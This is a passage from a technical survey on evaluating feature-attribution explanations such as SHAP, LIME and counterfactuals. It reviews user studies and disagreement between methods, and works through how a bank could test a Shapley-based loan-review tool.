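| Feature importance (LIME) | 2.13 | 2.33 | Second |
| Rules | 2.33 | 2.38 | Highest |
| Counterfactuals | 2.07 | 2.38 | Lowest |

Only the counterfactual group improved significantly, by 0.31 decisions (p = 0.002). It was also the least satisfied group. A developer who chose explanations by user satisfaction would have picked the rules, which produced almost no gain.

The evidence for counterfactuals is weaker than the p-value suggests. All three groups ended with nearly the same score, and the counterfactual group gained more because it had started lower. Random assignment can produce a gap in starting scores, and a group that starts low by chance tends to score higher the next time. The published figures also imply that the counterfactual group's advantage over LIME, 0.11 decisions, is smaller than its standard error of about 0.15. A control group that decided twice without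 an explanation would have shown how much people improve just by looking again.

Half the predictions in this test were wrong, so someone who accepted them all would score 2 out of 4. Anything that makes people more sceptical of the model is therefore likely to raise the average score. LIME reduced agreement with the AI by 0.27 decisions, and people who were told that the model was only 63% accurate did better even before they saw an explanation. With a model that is usually right, the same scepticism could lower people's accuracy.

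### Clinicians' trust and clinicians' decisions

Recent studies in hospitals have mostly measured what clinicians think of explanations. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, showed 39 nurses and physicians five realistic patient records that a model had marked as high-risk. For each patient, the clinicians saw a counterfactual, a rule and attributions from Integrated Gradients, in random order.

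The clinicians rated their agreement with several statements, such as that the explanation had increased their trust, on a scale from −2 to 2. Attributions averaged 0.54 for trust, compared with 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Attributions also scored highest for understanding of the model and of the explanation. The clinicians ranked the five features they thought mattered most for each patient, and attributions led to the most changes in these lists.

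The changed rankings are evidence that clinicians took notice of the attributions, but there was no correct ranking to compare them with. The experiment also could not detect over-reliance, because an expert had confirmed that all five patients looked high-risk. Greater trust was appropriate for these patients, but it could be harmful for a patient whom the model had wrongly marked as high-risk.

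Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals about three explanations of one patient's risk: SHAP, counterfactuals and rules. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting possible actions and found the rules too superficial. The interviews can help in designing a screen that clinicians will be willing to use. However, the participants made no treatment decisions, so their preference for SHAP is not evidence that it would improve care.

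In one study that Haas and colleagues review, radiologists who saw heatmaps explaining an AI system's output made more accurate diagnoses than those who used the system without heatmaps, but they also overruled the system less often when it was wrong. Accuracy could still rise if the heatmaps also led radiologists to accept more of the system's correct outputs. By the formula for following right and wrong predictions, the gain would shrink in a hospital where the system made more mistakes, and could become a loss.

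## How a single metric misleads, and how to combine several

An explainer can score perfectly on almost any single metric and still fail the people who use it. The lending model f(x) = 4x₁ + 2x₂ + 6x₁x₃ shows this for most kinds of test. Its exact Shapley values are (7, 2, 3) for the input (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0.

### Explainers that pass one test and fail their users

Stability is the easiest property to achieve without explaining the model. An explainer that returns (7, 2, 3) for every applicant never varies with the seed, the background rows or the input. But an applicant with input (0, 1, 0) scores only 2, all of it from feature 2, and this explainer still credits feature 1 with 7 points. Checking that the attributions add up to the score would expose the error. However, an explainer that divides each score equally among the features, giving (4, 4, 4) for the first applicant, passes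 that check and also gives the same result on every run.

Shapley values can have no estimation error and still be unhelpful if the baseline doesn't suit the user's question. If the baseline is another applicant with input (1, 1, 0), the exact values become (0, 0, 6). They correctly describe how the two applicants differ, but someone who wants to know what produced the score of 12 learns nothing about features 1 and 2. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) describes the same effect in neural networks, where a feature that matters under one baseline can become irrelevant under another.

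Attributions can rank features well even when their sizes are meaningless. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* introduces Ra-NEM, which trains a network to produce attributions that directly optimise the insertion or deletion area. Each training step adds random noise to the attributions, keeps the k highest features for a random k, and compares the model's output on those features with its output on the full input. Only the order of the noisy attributions affects this comparison, so adding 5 to every attribution would change nothing. Ra-NEM's attributions also did well on a sensitivity metric and passed the test of scrambled weights. They may rank pixels very well, but an attribution of 5 does not represent five units of anything. A high score is also weaker evidence when a developer has tuned the explainer to the metric, which *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*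 (2023) shows is easy to do for metrics based on removing features.

Faithfulness tests, like the explanations they assess, can credit a feature that carries no information about the outcome by itself. Suppose a model predicts repayment from x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is last month's income and x₂ is a one-off bonus included in it. The bonus alone carries no information about repayment, but removing it makes the predictions worse, so a method that gives it a large attribution appears faithful. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) describes examples where removing such a feature worsens predictions, and notes that Shapley values also rely on the idea of removing features. The attribution gives a developer a correct account of the model, but a manager would be wrong to conclude from it that bonuses affect repayment.

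The score on a computational task may depend on only a small part of the explanation. If the task is to keep the single most useful feature, an explainer that returns (12, 0, 0) scores as well as one that returns the exact values. But someone who relied on its zero for feature 3 might conclude that the applicant's guarantor can safely withdraw, when the lender would then reject the loan. Explainers that compute different quantities can also get nearly the same task score. Interventional and path-dependent TreeSHAP use different value functions, but when Selbæk and Hammer used attributions from each to reproduce a model's predictions, the two methods scored 0.814 and 0.813 on one family of tree models, and 0.857 and 0.859 on another. Selbæk and Hammer note that people usually leave the choice of value function to the software's default.

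The easiest way to raise a reviewer's confidence is to show only evidence that supports the prediction. Suppose a model predicts a 22% risk of default for an applicant, against an average of 12%, with exact attributions of +9 points for debts, +5 for loan amount and −4 for income. A screen that lists only the features pushing towards the prediction would omit income. For a low-risk applicant, it would list only the features that lower the risk. Every number is exact, but the screen looks equally convincing whether the model is right or wrong, so it can't help a reviewer decide when to doubt the model.

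People's ratings of usefulness can also mislead. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) had participants predict a detector's decisions before and after seeing explanations. Participants rated LIME the most useful of three methods, but those who saw its explanations did 13.12% worse afterwards (p = 0.006). SHAP produced the best results, although the improvement was not statistically significant, and those who saw its explanations disagreed that they would help them do better.

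A poor score can also mislead. The estimate (11, 0, 1) has a mean squared error of 8, but it ranks all three features correctly, so a lender who has to name one main reason could still use it.

All these failures can happen by accident, but Sarpong and Commey also review evidence that developers can deliberately make a discriminatory model's attributions look harmless.

### How often explanation methods disagree

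People who have no reference value often run a second explanation method and look for agreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all of them thought attribution values from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top features, their order and their signs.

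Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into metrics. Suppose one method gives +9 for debts, +5 for loan amount and −4 for income, and another gives +6, −2 and −5 for the same features. Both methods have the same top-3 set, so their feature agreement is 1. Only debts has the same rank in both, so the rank agreement is 1/3. The signs match for debts and income, so the sign agreement is 2/3.

The researchers compared KernelSHAP, LIME and four gradient-based methods on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. Sampling error in the Shapley values can't explain this, because the data have only seven features and KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 coalitions. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. But KernelSHAP and LIME had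 a rank correlation of 0.90 on images divided into segments. A single median for the whole study, such as the one Sarpong and Commey give, doesn't show how much agreement depends on the data and the methods.

Many of these methods compute different quantities, so disagreement doesn't show that one of them is wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, then comparing their value functions and baselines, and then measuring each method's error against a run with a larger budget. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after these checks.

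A credit example in *XALIGN* (2026) shows where the checks would help. TreeSHAP, LIME and KernelSHAP all gave the youngest applicants positive attributions for age. For several older groups, TreeSHAP and LIME gave negative attributions, while KernelSHAP's were close to zero. *XALIGN* recommends presenting regions where the methods disagree as uncertain, which is sensible for LIME. But TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both meant to produce Shapley values, so a tester should be able to trace their difference to the output explained, the background data, the value function or the sampling.

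Averaging the methods' rankings doesn't resolve their disagreement. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them differently, with a rank correlation of 0.52 that was not significant for so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP. Averaging the two ranks would put it sixth, a rank neither method gave it.

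Agreement between two explainers doesn't prove that their explanations are accurate. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement to a model's training objective, so developers can increase it without establishing that either explanation is correct.

### How practitioners choose a method

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of disagreements and the gradient method Gradient × Input in only 7.0%. Of the reasons they gave, about a third concerned a method's theory or publication date, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that an explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find a fault, because an explanation that exposes one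 is likely to look surprising.

Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a metric such as fidelity. This sample is too small to estimate how common each response is.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found similar habits among 34 researchers and practitioners. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method, and 52.9% cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity and 29.4% rigorous research backing. Among them, 44.1% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only 11.8% had run a user study.

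About three quarters of these respondents still found explanations at least moderately helpful, though Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports less favourable results from interviews with 15 experts in language processing. All had used SHAP, LIME or both, but only four said their explanation methods met their goals.

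### Starting an evaluation from the decision

A bank could evaluate an explanation tool by working through the tests in order and stopping at the first failure. Suppose its neural network predicts the risk of default from 12 entries on an application form. Applications with a predicted risk between 15% and 25% go to a reviewer, who has time to verify two entries before deciding whether to lend. The tool would list the two entries that raise the predicted risk most. Reviewers would use the list to choose which entries to verify, so the bank wants it to help them find mistakes that would change the lending decision.

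If the reviewers wanted to know what the risk would be without a guarantor, the evaluation should stop here, because Shapley values are the wrong tool for that question. Running the model on the application with the guarantor removed gives the exact answer, whereas subtracting the guarantor's attribution can lead to the wrong decision.

Next, the bank chooses a value function. The reviewers want to know which entries the model relies on, so marginal Shapley values are a reasonable choice. The background rows could be 200 recently approved applications or 200 drawn from all applicants. The bank computes exact values with both sets for 300 test cases. Each case has 2¹² = 4,096 coalitions and needs 819,200 predictions per set, so the 300 cases need about 246 million per set. If the two sets produce different lists for many cases and nobody can say which comparison the reviewers need, the bank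 should stop, because more computation won't show which set to use. Suppose the reviewers want to know why an application looks riskier than those the bank approves. The bank should then use the approved applications.

### Deriving the error tolerance

The tolerance depends on which errors would lead a reviewer to check the wrong entry. For one applicant, the highest exact values might be 5.0 percentage points for debts, 3.2 for income and 2.0 for loan amount. The list changes only if loan amount overtakes income, so the errors in those two estimates would together have to close a gap of 1.2 points.

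Suppose the bank finds from past reviews that when two features have Shapley values within 1 point of each other, it makes little difference which one a reviewer checks. Two features more than 1 point apart can't swap places if each estimate is within 0.5 points of its exact value. The bank therefore requires all 12 estimates to be that accurate for at least 95% of applications.

If the errors are unbiased and normally distributed, a standard error of about 0.17 points per feature is enough. This is 0.5 divided by 2.87, which allows for 12 chances of a large error. If a trial with 200 coalitions has a standard error of 0.35 points, and the variance is inversely proportional to the budget, the bank needs about 200 × (0.35/0.17)² ≈ 850 coalitions.

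The bank then compares the estimates with the exact values for the 300 test cases, using the same background rows for both. It stops if too many cases exceed the error tolerance. If the error keeps falling as the number of coalitions grows, the bank probably sampled too few. If the error levels off, the estimator is probably biased or the value functions differ, for example because of an unnoticed software default.

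### Checking stability and behaviour

To test stability, the bank reruns the tool with new seeds and counts how often the two listed entries change. If entries with very different values often replace each other, the budget is probably still too small. The bank then draws new background samples of approved applications. If these change the list much more often than new seeds do, the sample is too small, and increasing it from 200 to 800 rows should halve the standard error from that source.

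Recording the same information differently can also change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the same cases before and after numerical features were grouped into ranges. The study also measured how much the attributions changed when only the seed changed, to allow for random variation. KernelSHAP's attribution for age changed by more than this in all six planned comparisons, and LIME's did in two. Only 0.8% to 5.8% of predicted classes changed, but a large majority of cases had a materially different SHAP attribution. If a similar test changes the bank's lists, the bank has to settle how it defines its features before going further, even if its predictions are stable.

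To test behaviour, the bank replaces the two listed entries with values from approved applications and checks whether the predicted risk falls more than when it replaces two random entries. If it doesn't, the program may be explaining an old version of the model or reading the columns in the wrong order. This check uses the same replacement rule as the value function, so it favours marginal values and can't confirm that they were the right choice.

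The bank also needs a test with a known answer. It could alter a branch code in the training data so that the code predicts default, train a copy of the model on that data, and confirm that the copy relies on the code. If the branch code doesn't move up the tool's lists for the copy, the tool is missing the kind of fault the bank wants it to reveal.

### Testing the task and the reviewers

The task test needs applications with known mistakes. Records of past reviews are a poor source because they contain only the mistakes that reviewers looked for. The bank should instead check every entry in randomly chosen applications until it has found, say, 300 where correcting one entry would have changed the decision. It can then count how often that entry appears on the tool's list.

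Choosing two of the 12 entries at random would include the right one in 17% of cases. A stronger method for comparison replaces one entry at a time with values from approved applications and lists the two entries with the largest effects. This takes 12 coalitions in addition to the full one, compared with 850 for the Shapley estimates. If the Shapley list includes the right entry in 63% of cases and the simpler list in 62%, the bank should stop and use the simpler one. Averaging over coalitions hasn't added anything useful to this decision, even if the Shapley values are exact.

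If the Shapley list does clearly better, the bank can test it on reviewers. It randomly assigns applications to three conditions: the score alone, the score with the tool's list, and the score with a list from a different application. Staff have already verified every entry, so the bank can count how many mistakes that change a decision the reviewers find, and measure how long they take. It also records how often they accept right predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

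The failures have different causes. If the real list works no better than one from another application, its content isn't helping, perhaps because reviewers ignore it or already know where to look. If reviewers become more confident but find no more mistakes, the display is making the predictions more convincing without helping reviewers judge them. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' audit found a similar pattern, in which confidence rose but accuracy did not improve. If reviewers accept more wrong predictions, the bank should withdraw or redesign the list, even if average accuracy has improved.

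Moshkovitz and colleagues propose checking whether an automated metric predicts people's performance on a particular task and, if it does, using it as a cheaper complement to studies with people, not a full replacement. The bank could check whether lists that score better on the task test also help reviewers find more mistakes. If they do, it could use the task test to screen new versions and repeat the reviewer study less often.

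### When estimation error is enough

An engineer who replaces the estimator with a faster one, but keeps the same value function, background rows and display, can compare the errors without going through the whole process. Both programs estimate the same numbers, so if both meet the tolerance, the bank has already decided to accept any differences between their lists. The engineer can choose between them by running time or by how often they miss the tolerance.

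That reasoning fails if the new program uses different background rows or path-dependent values, because a lower error would then be measured against a different quantity. It also fails if the bank starts to show the amounts as well as the names. A tolerance of 0.5 points keeps errors from changing the list of names, but it may be too loose for telling an applicant that income added 0.6 points to the risk.

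### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which they say is not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the bank's tool, assuming that the bank raised the background sample to 800 rows and that the tool passed its tests.

| Checklist item | Disclosure for the loan-review tool |
|---|---|
| R1. Model and output | Neural network and its training data; predicted probability of default for one application |
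| R2. Features and display | Twelve form entries, with age in years; only the two highest positive values appear |
| R3. Baseline or reference data | 800 recently approved applications, with the dates and sampling method |
| R4. Value function | Marginal |
| R5. Sampling design | Regression on 850 coalitions, with the rule for choosing them |
| R6. Axioms | All four for the exact values; the estimates add up exactly but may treat identical features slightly differently |
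| R7. Approximation and randomness | Seeds, standard errors and the share of test cases within 0.5 points |
| R8. Sanity checks | Change in attributions after scrambling the model's weights |
| R9. Faithfulness and stability | Fall in risk after replacing the listed entries; share of lists that change with new seeds or background rows |
| R10. Known failure modes | Correlated entries can create unrealistic applications; attributions are not causal effects |

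Sarpong and Commey fill in the checklist for a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit-risk model with 14 features and 1,000 reference rows, but their short answers leave gaps. Under R7, they write that the computation is exact and has no sampling error. This is true for the average over those 1,000 rows, but another sample of rows would give somewhat different values. Under R9, they report an infidelity of 0.012 but no stability metric, although the item requires both kinds of metric.

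No item covers how well an explanation works in a task or for its users. The bank should therefore add the decision the tool supports, the reason for its error tolerance, and the results of the task test against the simpler list. For the reviewer study, it should report how many people took part, how many mistakes they found in each condition, and how often they accepted correct and incorrect predictions.
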